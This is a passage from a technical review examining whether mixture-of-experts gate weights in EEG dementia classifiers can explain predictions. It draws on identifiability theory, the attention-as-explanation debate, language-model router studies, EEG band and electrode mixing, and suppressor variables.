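| 1 | −x | 0.90 | 0.25 | −x | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 2 | ln 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | ln 10 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 3 | x | 0.10 | 0.25 | x + ln 9 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Models A and B make the same prediction at every value of $x$. For example, both predict 0.5 at $x = 0$ and about 0.195 at $x = 2$. But at $x = 0$, model A gives experts 1 and 3 equal gate weights, while model B gives expert 3 nine times the weight of expert 1.

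Tran and colleagues regard such cases as degenerate because training is very unlikely to produce exactly even spacing. Almost even spacing may still cause problems in practice, though. Models with such slopes can make almost identical predictions from different weights, and a small dataset may not be enough to distinguish them.

The assumption that gate scores are linear matters more for EEG models, because VMoGE's gate passes its features through a learned function first. A flexible gate can compensate for changes that a linear one cannot. Suppose the constant outputs in the earlier model change from +1 and −1 to +2 and −2. If the gate's weight for delta also changes from 0.90 to 0.70 in one case and from 0.20 to 0.35 in the other, the scores are still 0.8 and −0.6. Even larger outputs could bring the weights arbitrarily close to an even split without changing the scores.

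Limiting the experts' outputs reduces this freedom. If $u$ is a probability that sometimes reaches 0.9, the rescaled expert $1.6u$ would have to output 1.44, which is not a probability. If each expert reads its own band, the bands can vary independently, and each expert's output covers the whole range from 0 to 1, then constant weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are the only ones that fit, because lowering either weight would require that expert to exceed its range. Mixing probabilities, as in the second form of VMoGE, therefore constrains the weights more than mixing logits does, but it does not make them unique in general, as the table shows.

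Nguyen, Akbarian and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory for Softmax Gating Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts*, studied classifiers whose experts output probabilities. They state that, once a convention fixes the common shift, such a model is identifiable if the gate depends on the input and the experts differ from one another. The pair of models in the table meets both requirements, so the result seems to need a further condition on the gate slopes. Bariletto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models*, require the differences between slopes to be distinct, and prove that mixtures of normal distributions are then identifiable up to the common shift.

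*On Least Square Estimation in Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for a plain weighted sum of outputs. For sigmoid gates, *Sigmoid Gating is More Sample Efficient than Softmax Gating* (2024) proves that even the shift is determined, but the proof assumes that no expert's output is a multiple or a combination of other possible experts' outputs. An expert with a freely adjustable output scale violates this assumption. If its output is $u$, then $0.8u$ and $0.4\,(2u)$ are the same function, so a constant sigmoid weight of 0.8 could equally be 0.4 with the expert's output doubled.

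Identifiability also assumes unlimited data. Nguyen and colleagues found that estimates converge extremely slowly as data are added when an expert's output stops depending on the input, as with the constant experts above. For such an expert, a small change in how the gate responds to the input has the same effect on the probability of a given class, up to a constant factor, as a small change in how the expert responds. This makes it very hard to tell from the data which of the two is responsible.

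In favourable cases, the error in the estimated parameters shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ observations, so going from 100 observations to 10,000 cuts the error by a factor of ten. In the collapsed case, the error may shrink only as $1/\log n$, so the same increase would halve it. VMoGE's public dataset covers only 88 people. Separate training runs of a network can also end with different weights, which adds to the uncertainty.

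### Conditions for a valid reading

Gate weights measure reliance if a model meets three conditions. First, each expert must receive information only from its own band, which can be hard to arrange because experts' inputs can overlap. Second, the gate must be constant or depend on something people can understand. Third, the experts' outputs must vary by similar amounts from one recording to another.

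With separate inputs and a constant gate, the gate term in the derivative disappears:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_b} = g_b \, \frac{\partial y_b}{\partial x_b}$$

Let $d_b$ be the standard deviation of expert $b$'s output across recordings. A typical change in that output moves the prediction by $g_b\, d_b$. If $d_b$ is the same for every expert, the obvious reading of the weights is correct, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 mean that the delta expert typically moves the prediction four times as far as the alpha expert.

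The condition on scale is necessary because constant gates are the ones that allow free rescaling. Suppose $u$ and $v$ both have a standard deviation of 1. In the rescaled model, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the standard deviations are 1.6 and 0.4. Someone looking only at these weights might infer that the model relies equally on both experts, but multiplying the weights by the standard deviations gives 0.8 and 0.2 for both models. A designer could prevent this problem by standardising each expert's output before the gate combines them, and a reader could correct for it afterwards if the standard deviations were published.

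Constant weights are the same for every patient, so they describe the model's general behavior and cannot explain why it classified one person as having dementia. A compromise is a gate whose only input is a known fact about the recording. Jacobs and Jordan's gate similarly received only a signal for the current task. An EEG gate could receive only whether the patient's eyes were open or closed. The weights would then be constant within each condition, and the reason they differed between conditions would be clear.

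Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use coefficients that change slowly with the input. If a gate that reads the recording itself behaves this way, its weights approximately describe how the prediction reacts to small changes in that recording. They are less informative about large changes, such as removing a band altogether. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also expect every $h_i$ to be something a person can interpret, and a familiar label on a band expert is not enough to make its output interpretable.

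VMoGE fails at least two of the three conditions. Its gate is a network that takes every band as input, and its experts' logits have no common scale.

### Partial repairs

The simplest improvement is to report each weight multiplied by its expert's output. VMoGE already computes both numbers for every recording, so this takes almost no extra computation. The product shows the size and direction of each expert's contribution. Under a constant gate, it also stays the same if the weight is reduced and the expert's output is scaled up to compensate, since $0.8u = 0.5\,(1.6u)$.

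The products still don't show how the gate uses its input. In the model with constant experts, they are 0.9 for delta and −0.1 for alpha, so they point to the wrong band, as the weights did. They also don't remove every ambiguity about the weights. At $x = 0$ in the table, the product for expert 2 is 0.25 in model A and 0.41 in model B.

A more detailed method also looks inside each expert. In *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection*, Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026) classify programs as malicious or benign from graphs whose nodes are blocks of instructions and whose edges are possible jumps between them. Six experts summarise each graph with different statistics, such as the mean or maximum over its nodes. The gate takes all six summaries as input and, in the main version, keeps the two experts with the highest weights and rescales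 those weights to sum to one.

To explain a prediction, Shokouhinejad and colleagues run an attribution method on each selected expert, which gives every edge $j$ a score $\beta_{i,j}$ for its importance to expert $i$. They then combine the scores using the gate weights $\alpha_i$:

$$\beta_j = \sum_i \alpha_i \, \beta_{i,j}$$

In a band model, the same formula would score each electrode's features within the delta expert and multiply those scores by delta's weight. The results would be more useful than a single number for the band, because a clinician could see whether the delta expert was responding to the frontal electrodes, where the signal from eye movements is strongest, or to the rest of the scalp.

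However, the formula treats the gate weights as fixed, and the attribution method is applied only to the experts' predictions. The gate takes the same graph as input, so changing one edge can alter the weights. In the model with constant experts, every attribution inside an expert would be zero, so the combined explanation would assign no importance to any feature, even though a change in alpha moved the score from 0.8 to −0.6.

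Shokouhinejad and colleagues suggest optionally normalising each expert's scores to make them easier to compare, but this can also bring back the problem of scale. If normalisation gives an expert with a tiny effect the same range of scores as an expert with a large one, the gate weights alone determine which expert dominates the explanation. Without that step, constant rescaling affects neither the combined scores nor the products, but the combined scores are still subject to the other ambiguities, such as the one in the table.

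Shokouhinejad and colleagues used the same attribution method to explain five versions of the model, including one that weighted all experts equally. They tested the explanations by counting how often the predicted label changed when they deleted the highest-scoring edges, and when they kept only those edges. The explanations did best for the version with two experts per program and a training penalty for uneven use of the experts. The tests show that explanations were more faithful for some versions than for others, but not whether weighting the attributions by the gate made them better than attributions that also follow the gate.

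Attributions of that last kind can be produced by applying a gradient-based method to the model's final output instead of to the separate experts, so that it follows changes through the gate too. Such a method also gives the same result for any two models that make identical predictions everywhere, even if their gates and experts differ, because their derivatives are identical. It is less reliable for models that use only a few experts at a time. *Router Drift Control* shows that the derivative for an unselected expert's gate score is zero while the selection stays fixed, so gradients miss the jump that occurs when a change in the input brings in a different expert. VMoGE would not have this problem because it blends all its experts. But an explanation of this kind no longer uses the gate weights as evidence, and the same method would work for a network with no gate.

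## Evidence from attention weights and language-model routers

Language-model researchers treated learned weights as explanations before EEG researchers did. They used attention weights, and they have argued since 2019 about whether the practice is justified. An attention layer gives each word in a text a score, converts the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted sum of the vectors that represent the words. A softmax gate does the same calculation with experts instead of words.

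### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models for tasks such as judging film reviews and answering questions about news articles. Two tasks used hospital discharge summaries, one to recognise diabetes and the other to tell acute from chronic anaemia. Most of the models first passed the text through a BiLSTM, a network that reads in both directions, so each word's vector also carried information about the words around it.

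Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. They compared attention with gradients, which show how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input, and with leave-one-out, the change in the prediction when they deleted a word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. With the BiLSTM, the average τ for attention ranged across tasks from 0.08 to 0.47 against gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 against leave-one-out. A simpler encoder that processed every word separately agreed much better with gradients, with τ between 0.48 and 0.84. On the anaemia task, τ rose from about 0.42 with the BiLSTM to 0.81 with the simpler encoder.

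Jain and Wallace kept the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients, so the gradients leave out the second route described earlier, through the weights. This omission cannot explain the poor agreement with attention, because the results were similar for leave-one-out, which deletes a word and lets the weights change. Jain and Wallace did not treat either measure as the truth about a model, but the two measures generally agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

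They then tested whether different weights would change the prediction. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", yet the model's score was 0.01 with both. Such alternatives were common. The main exception was diabetes. When the model had detected the disease, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words in the notes were decisive.

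Later that year, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) gave attention a test that was easier to pass. They ignored the earlier layers and tested only whether the weights correctly ranked the importance of the vectors that the attention layer received. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the final classification layer again. Without rescaling, the summed vector would have shrunk in a way that did not occur in training. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes per task.

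Removing the vector with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but the effect was often tiny. In models that weighted whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per document, at least 84% of the documents in every dataset kept their label after either removal.

Serrano and Smith also removed vectors one after another until the label changed. A good ranking should achieve this with few removals. Ranking by attention weight did better than a random order. But for every model with an encoder that mixed information between words, ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than ranking by attention weight at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. These gradients measured how the decision responded to each attention weight. Multiplying them by the weights often gave a slightly better ranking. In a weighted sum of expert scores, the gradient with respect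 to a gate weight is that expert's output, so this product corresponds to the weight times the output. The result therefore gives some experimental support for reporting that product for EEG models.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and found a separate alternative for each text, whereas a real model has to produce the weights for all texts with one set of parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought the search was too easy. A binary classifier reduces a text to one number, and the film reviews in their data averaged 179 words, so many sets of weights will give that number.

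They therefore trained alternative models to match the original model's predictions while moving their attention weights away from the original ones. They also fed the weights from the original and alternative models to a simple network that processed each word on its own, to test whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, for the four tasks they studied in full.

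| Task | Original model | Model with equal weights | Alternative model | Simple network with original weights | Simple network with alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Sentiment of single sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

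Training produced alternative models with very different attention weights, which differed from the originals' by 0.58 to 0.65 on average, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. Only the diabetes model lost much accuracy, and a less extreme alternative, at a distance of 0.41, classified diabetes as well as the original did. Jain and Wallace's central finding therefore holds under the stricter test, though Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights were harder to change than the original search had suggested.

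The simple network did much worse with the alternative weights on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary training teaches attention something meaningful about which words matter. That seems right, but showing that the weights are useful to another network doesn't establish that the words with higher weights had more influence on the original model's predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's comparison of attention weights with equal weights is perhaps the most practical part of their paper. On two further news-classification tasks, equal weights lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01. They dropped these tasks from the rest of the study because weights that a model does not need cannot explain its success.

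Their overall verdict depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They acknowledge that the alternative weights are a reason for caution if the explanation must be faithful, but someone who wants a plausible explanation can accept that several exist for the same prediction.

### Where later work left the argument

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the large literature that this dispute produced. Some of the studies it describes found attention informative about grammar, where particular parts of a model attend to particular parts of speech. Others found that attention explained less in text classification. Vashishth and colleagues, for instance, argued that attention over a single text works like a gating unit, and that its weights therefore do not explain the model's reasoning. This argument is discouraging for EEG classifiers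 with expert gating, because the weights offered as explanations come from a gate.

Bibal and colleagues also describe an effect that Bai and colleagues named "combinatorial shortcuts". Suppose someone adds the meaningless tokens A, B and C to every document. The model may learn a vector for A that resembles the one for "good", and attention can then select A in positive documents. Every document contains the same three tokens, so any information they provide about a document comes from which one attention selects. In the earlier example of two experts with constant outputs, the gate likewise made the diagnosis by choosing between them.

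The argument remains unresolved. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical study, found no definitive theoretical support for either side. More recent work emphasizes changing the model and observing what happens. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites early experiments in which researchers removed attention heads, the parallel attention units within a layer. Some heads with high weights mattered little, while heads with lower average weights were essential for unusual inputs.

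Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased the attention that language models give to articles, prepositions and punctuation, and confirmed a rise of 16–24%. Retrieval of earlier context did not improve in GPT-2 or a small LLaMA model, and the effects in OPT roughly cancelled out. Retrieval may have worsened in a larger LLaMA model, but they ran it with only two random seeds. They conclude that these tokens contribute through the information in their vectors and not through the amount of attention they receive. The evidence for this is incomplete, because they confirmed the rise in attention over a distance of five tokens but found no retrieval benefit at distances of 40 to 90.

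Interventions can also mislead if they put a model in a state that did not occur in training, which was part of Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this by counting importance scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance, and only if training has prepared the model for those changes.

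### Do language-model experts have subjects?

Many large language models now contain mixtures of experts. A typical layer has dozens of experts, and a router gives each one a softmax weight for every token (a word or part of one). Only the few experts with the highest weights process the token. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, so researchers have to infer what each one does. Many expected to find experts for subjects such as mathematics or law.

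Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, tested this expectation on three models: OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each has 64 or 128 experts per layer and uses six or eight of them for each token. The researchers sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, into nine domains and averaged every expert's routing weight within each domain. They then measured the overlap between two domains' lists of top experts by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged about 0.87 in all three models, where 1 would mean identical lists.

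A small group of experts therefore ranked highly whatever the subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues call this group a "standing committee". In the layers they present in detail, committees of two to five experts received 30% to 70.5% of the total routing weight.

The overlap may partly reflect the format of the questions, because the researchers recorded the weights at the last token by default, and multiple-choice questions on law and chemistry may end similarly. Their "Expert Contribution Index" is also misleadingly named, because it is only the average routing weight and does not account for the experts' outputs.

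Wang, Xu and colleagues also disabled the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time, and redistributed its weight. In the three layers they highlight, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12%, 9% and 3%, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to at least 36%. The committee clearly matters for the model's performance, but we can't tell whether it matters more than other experts because, as they acknowledge, they did not systematically disable random experts for comparison.

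Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) propose in *RouterInterp* that subject labels fit so badly because an expert handles many narrow, unrelated topics. To test this on OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. For every expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. They then sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters.

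In both models, an expert's 20 features fell into about 11 clusters on average, compared with one for an expert with a single subject and roughly 17 for a random assignment. The experts were therefore varied but not arbitrary. One expert responded both to programming directives in C and C++ and to herbs and spices.

Their method, RouterInterp, combines an expert's features into a written description, which a second language model uses to predict when the router will choose that expert. The average F1 score was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Lists of the tokens that most often went to each expert scored only 0.30 and 0.34, and always predicting "chosen" would score 0.26. The descriptions are clearly informative, though far from complete. Even a perfect description of when the router chooses an expert would not explain how that expert changes the output.

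Designers can make a router's choice of expert easier to follow. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) give every expert a learned reference vector and weight the experts by how closely these vectors match the token's own vector. The similarity scores show why a token went to a particular expert. Predictions were almost as good as with an ordinary router, but the experts were no more specialised. Ternovtsii and Bilak do not claim that readable routing explains what happens inside an expert.

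### Changing the experts

The same researchers intervened on experts to find out what they do in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026). Their models were small, with 76 to 84 million parameters, but had 1,024 very simple experts in each of eight layers. Each expert could push the model's internal state along only one direction. Ternovtsii and Bilak translated these directions into the words each expert makes more likely, then used those words to label experts as "temporal" or "geographic", for example. About 15% of the experts had a clear, single meaning.

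They then tested the labels in several ways:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Disable the expert with the highest weight in one layer for "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" | Probability of "brain" as the next word fell from 15.6% to 3.9% |
| Block a temporal expert | Probability of temporal words fell by 34% |
| Block a geographic expert | Probability of geographic words fell by 23% |
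| Block an expert for numbers or for connecting words such as "moreover" | Almost no change |
| Steer the router towards a temporal expert | Probability of temporal words rose by a median of 321% over 44 prompts |
| Rewrite a geographic expert's output | Probability of geographic words fell by 46%, with no change on control prompts |

These results show that an expert's label can correspond to a real effect on the output. Each label still needs its own test, because blocking made no difference for two of the four experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute this to the router, which rarely selected those two experts for the test prompts.

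Blocking a random expert had no effect, but a random expert would seldom have been active anyway, because each layer has 1,024 experts and uses only a few for any token. Blocking another active expert with a similar weight would have been a better control. It is also unclear whether the findings extend to the more complex experts of large models. Lasy and colleagues cite one encouraging case, in which disabling a small set of experts reliably changed whether a model refused unsafe requests. They add that such a result shows that an expert takes part in a behaviour, but that the expert may also do much else.

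### What applies to EEG gates

There is little need to search for each expert's speciality in a model like VMoGE, which assigns a frequency band to each of its four experts. The model also blends all four, so no expert can drop out entirely.

Having few experts also reduces the scope for alternative weights, but less than one might expect. Suppose the delta, theta, alpha and beta experts output 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a recording. Weights of 0.50, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10 give a score of 1.1, and so do weights of 0.15, 0.82, 0.01 and 0.02. Delta looks dominant under the first set and theta under the second. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies here, because this is only one recording and a real gate would have to produce such weights consistently. Researchers could test whether a gate can do so by training an alternative one, as they did for attention.

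An even simpler test is to compare a model with a version that uses equal weights. If equal weights work as well, there is little reason to interpret the learned ones. The EEG model with seven experts for different types of abnormality might well fail this test, since it was barely more accurate than its single-expert version.

Because routers can form standing committees, it would also help to report how much an EEG gate's weights vary between patients and between diagnoses. If the gate favours delta for nearly every recording, a clinician learns little about the individual patient from its weights.

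RouterInterp's results raise the possibility that the gate gives the delta expert a high weight for several unrelated reasons, such as slow waves in one patient, eye movements in another and a missing alpha rhythm in a third. Even a full account of these reasons would not show that the prediction relies on delta.

EEG gate weights might still explain predictions better than attention weights did in the BiLSTM models. In experiments by Jain and Wallace and by Serrano and Smith, attention weights were more informative when the network had not mixed information across words before weighting them. Gate weights could have the same advantage if each expert processes one frequency band and receives no information from the others.

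## Whether each expert sees only its own band or region

A gate weight on the "alpha" expert can reflect alpha activity only if nothing else reaches that expert. This is hard to ensure in EEG because signals mix in the head and again when the laboratory chooses a reference. The feature calculation and the network's layers can mix them further.

### Relative band power

Each expert in VMoGE receives numbers that depend on the other three bands, because its input is relative band power, which divides each band's power by a total that includes all four. This is true even though Ding and colleagues chose adjacent bands that don't overlap, and their feature extractor processes each combination of band and electrode separately.

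Suppose an electrode records powers of 40, 20, 25 and 15 in arbitrary units, and then delta power doubles while everything else stays the same:

| Band | Power before | Share before | Power after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 40 | 0.400 | 80 | 0.571 |
| Theta | 20 | 0.200 | 20 | 0.143 |
| Alpha | 25 | 0.250 | 25 | 0.179 |
| Beta | 15 | 0.150 | 15 | 0.107 |

Alpha's share falls from 0.250 to 0.179 although alpha activity hasn't changed. The alpha expert would receive the same value if delta had stayed at 40 and alpha power had dropped from 25 to about 16.3, so its input at that electrode does not distinguish the two cases.

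This matters for Alzheimer's disease because slowing raises delta and theta power. An alpha expert could classify patients well just because that rise lowers alpha's share, and a high gate weight on that expert would then look like evidence about alpha. The single-band versions of VMoGE have the same weakness. They distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with AUCs of 0.85 using delta, 0.89 using theta, 0.80 using alpha and 0.76 using beta. Every band's share is therefore informative, but a large change in one band's activity would by itself alter all four shares.

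### Activity that crosses band borders

Absolute power removes this dependence, but some activity still ends up in the wrong band. A band-pass filter weakens frequencies gradually near its limits, so a 7.5 Hz rhythm passes partly through a filter meant for 8–13 Hz. Power spectra also blur frequencies. With the four-second windows that Ding and colleagues used, the usual tapering of each window's ends spreads a pure rhythm over about half a hertz on either side of its frequency.

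Blurring affects only rhythms near a border, but a slowed alpha rhythm is often near one. If the rhythm at the back of a patient's head slows from 9 to 7.5 Hz, it moves from the alpha expert's input to the theta expert's, although a neurologist reading the trace would recognise it as the same rhythm.

Harmonics carry a rhythm's activity well beyond its own frequency band. Brain rhythms are not perfect sine waves, so they contain components at multiples of their basic frequency. A 10 Hz alpha rhythm with sharp peaks therefore adds power at 20 and 30 Hz, which goes to the beta expert.

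The EEG also has a broadband background that spans all the bands. Its power declines with frequency $f$, roughly as

$$P(f) = \frac{b}{f^{\chi}}$$

where $b$ sets the overall level and the exponent $\chi$ sets how steeply the spectrum falls. The table gives the relative band powers for two spectra that consist of background alone, using VMoGE's band limits.

| Band | Share with χ = 1 | Share with χ = 1.5 |
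|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.462 | 0.723 |
| Theta | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| Alpha | 0.108 | 0.060 |
| Beta | 0.276 | 0.101 |

The steeper spectrum has a much larger share of its power in delta than the flatter one and only slightly more than half the share in alpha, even though neither contains any rhythm. A single change in the background therefore alters the input to all four experts. Using absolute power doesn't solve this, because a steeper background changes it too.

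### From the cortex to the electrode

Regional labels are less secure than band labels. Volume conduction makes each electrode's signal a weighted sum of many sources, which Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, treat as a linear model:

$$x_i = \sum_k a_{ik}\, s_k + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the signal at electrode $i$, $s_k$ is the activity of source $k$, $a_{ik}$ is how strongly that source reaches the electrode, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. A single source usually has non-zero $a_{ik}$ for many electrodes.

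The electrode nearest a source does not always record the largest of these values. Because the cortex is folded, a source in the wall of a fold points along the scalp instead of outwards. It produces its strongest voltages some distance away on either side, and very little directly above. An occipital expert therefore receives input from occipital electrodes, which record some activity from elsewhere and miss some of the activity beneath them. The same limit applies to the lobes in Ding and colleagues' regional maps.

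In *EEG-PRISM*, Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman (2026) give an idea of how much harder locations are to recover than frequencies. They simulated 400 recordings, each with one active source whose rhythm lay in one of four frequency ranges, and trained five networks to identify the range. They then scored the networks' inputs with standard attribution methods and converted the results into scores for frequencies and for brain sources.

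The highest-scoring band was correct in 94–100% of cases. The location fell in the correct region, out of five broad ones, in only 60–69% of cases, against 20% by chance, and was wrong by about 3 cm on average. For recordings of seizures, the region matched the onset area in the clinical notes about half the time. The simulation somewhat favours the bands, because Shama and colleagues defined the classes by frequency and chose the locations at random. But their method does at least model how signals from the sources reach the scalp, whereas labelling an expert only by its electrodes does not account for this.

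The reference adds further mixing. With an average reference, software subtracts the mean of all $C$ electrodes from each one:

$$x_i' = x_i - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} x_j$$

If a wave of 19 microvolts appears at O1 alone in a 19-electrode recording, subtracting the average of all electrodes leaves 18 microvolts at O1 and −1 at every other electrode. A frontal expert then receives a small, inverted copy of an occipital wave. Reference electrodes near the ear pick up activity from the nearby temporal lobes, and subtracting them puts that activity into every channel. Ding and colleagues used the average of two electrodes behind the ears where these were available and an average reference otherwise.

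A bipolar channel records the difference between two neighbouring electrodes. This cancels much of what both pick up from distant sources, so the channel is more local. But a channel such as T5–O1 joins a temporal electrode to an occipital one, so a designer who wants one expert per region has to assign it to the temporal expert, the occipital expert, both or neither.

### Mixing inside the network

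Even if every electrode recorded only the cortex beneath it, the network might combine signals from different electrodes before the gate weights them. VMoGE's experts do this in their graph layers. If O1 is linked to P3, and P3 to C3, then P3's features contain information from C3 after one layer, and O1's features contain it after two.

VMoGE uses two such layers per band. Each band has its own graph, so the band labels remain accurate after this mixing, but the features stored under an electrode's name no longer describe that electrode alone. A model with regional experts would have to remove every link between regions to prevent the same mixing between regions.

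Pretrained backbones mix electrodes much more thoroughly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a well-known example, *CBraMod*, on more than 9,000 hours of hospital EEG without diagnostic labels so that others could adapt it to specific tasks. CBraMod cuts each channel into one-second patches and first encodes each patch separately, so at this stage the features of an O1 patch still come only from O1.

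The separation ends at the next step, where CBraMod encodes each patch's position by adding the output of a convolution that spans neighbouring channels and seconds. The convolution reaches further across channels than across time. Neighbouring channels are adjacent in the data array but need not be close on the head. Wang, Zhao and colleagues, for example, list F8, on the right, immediately before T3, on the left.

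Twelve attention layers follow, each with eight heads. Four heads combine channels within the same second, and the other four combine seconds within the same channel. After two layers, every patch can depend on every other patch, because information can move along a channel in one layer and across channels in the next.

The pretraining task also encourages this mixing. Wang, Zhao and colleagues hid half of the patches and trained the network to reconstruct them from the rest. The network can reconstruct a hidden O1 patch only from other electrodes and other moments, so it learns to fill O1's position with information from them. All four attention designs they compared combine channels in some way, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a version without mixing would lose.

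The later backbone in *CodeBrain* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of positional convolution, so it too blends channels before its main layers. Those layers capture patterns over time, and each contains a sigmoid gate that scales the features it passes on. Removing the gates lowered Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, from 0.77 to 0.55 on a sleep-staging dataset and from 0.54 to 0.26 on an emotion dataset. But the gates act on features that already combine several channels, so their values cannot rank the electrodes.

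The same applies to a gate placed after a backbone, as in Wang, Yu and colleagues' evidence-only model, where the backbone is frozen. A weight of zero at O1 removes the features stored at O1's position, but information from O1 can still reach the classifier through features at other positions. A high weight at O1 may also preserve features that mostly reflect other electrodes. Because the gate selects features, connecting its weights to electrodes requires an additional test.

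### Useful inputs that carry no sign of disease

Suppose a designer solved all these problems and each expert received its own region and nothing else. The gate weights might then measure reliance correctly and still mislead readers about the disease. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explain why with a two-channel example. Channel 1 records a signal of interest $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records the disturbance alone:

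$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best classifier subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, because $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so it gives them weights of equal size, 1 and −1. If $s$ differs between patients and healthy people, the model needs channel 2 to recover it, even though channel 2 contains nothing related to the disease. Statisticians call an input like this a suppressor variable. It improves a prediction by removing noise from another input, but cannot predict the outcome by itself.

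Softmax gate weights can't be negative, but this offers no protection. An expert can reverse the sign of its output, and in another of Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues' examples the suppressor's weight is positive anyway. The average of channel 1 is 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the average of channel 2 is zero in both. Within each class, the channels have the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

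Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and channel 2 alone 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving channel 2, which has no information about the class, twice the weight of channel 1.

A mixture of experts can reproduce this classifier exactly. Each expert sees only its own channel and passes it on unchanged, and the gate always gives weights of 1/3 and 2/3. Channel 2 varies much less than channel 1, so a careful reader would multiply the weights by the standard deviations of the experts' outputs, which gives about 0.60 for channel 1 and 0.26 for channel 2. These values correctly show that the model relies on both channels, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that the disease affects both regions.

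How much weight a suppressor receives depends on the noise it shares with the informative channel. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the optimal weights for two channels whose noise has standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $c$. If only channel 1 is informative, then

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

The suppressor gets no weight when the noise is uncorrelated, but with equal noise levels and a correlation of 0.9, its weight is 90% as large as the informative channel's. Volume conduction and shared references both create correlated noise, so EEG electrodes are good candidates for suppressors. A frontal expert could help an occipital one by measuring eye movements, and a beta expert could help an alpha expert by measuring muscle activity.

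Later work extends the problem well beyond linear weights. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes two meanings of importance, influence on the model's decision and a statistical relation to the thing predicted, and argues that an input should be called important only if it has the statistical relation. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that explanation methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounders. A sedative taken by more patients than controls is a confounder, because its effect on the EEG correlates with the diagnosis in that dataset. A heartbeat that is equally strong in both groups can only be a suppressor.

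Haufe, Wilming and colleagues list popular methods that assign importance to suppressors, including gradients, Shapley values, LIME and permutation importance. Models designed to be interpretable, even sparse linear ones, have the same problem. Tests that remove an input and measure the drop in performance have it too, because removing channel 2 does make the classifier worse.

They count this as a failure of the methods. That seems too harsh if the purpose is to learn what a model's output depends on, since it does depend on channel 2. The objection is much stronger when someone uses the explanation to discover biomarkers or to check a model against medical knowledge. A neurologist who saw a high weight on a region that the disease spares might reject a model that was sensibly using that region to remove noise.

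The word "relies" is ambiguous here. Altering the signal in channel 2 alone changes the score, but a stronger heartbeat changes both channels together and leaves $x_1 - x_2$ the same. The model therefore relies on the channel but not on the heartbeat, and anyone explaining the model needs to state which of the two they mean.

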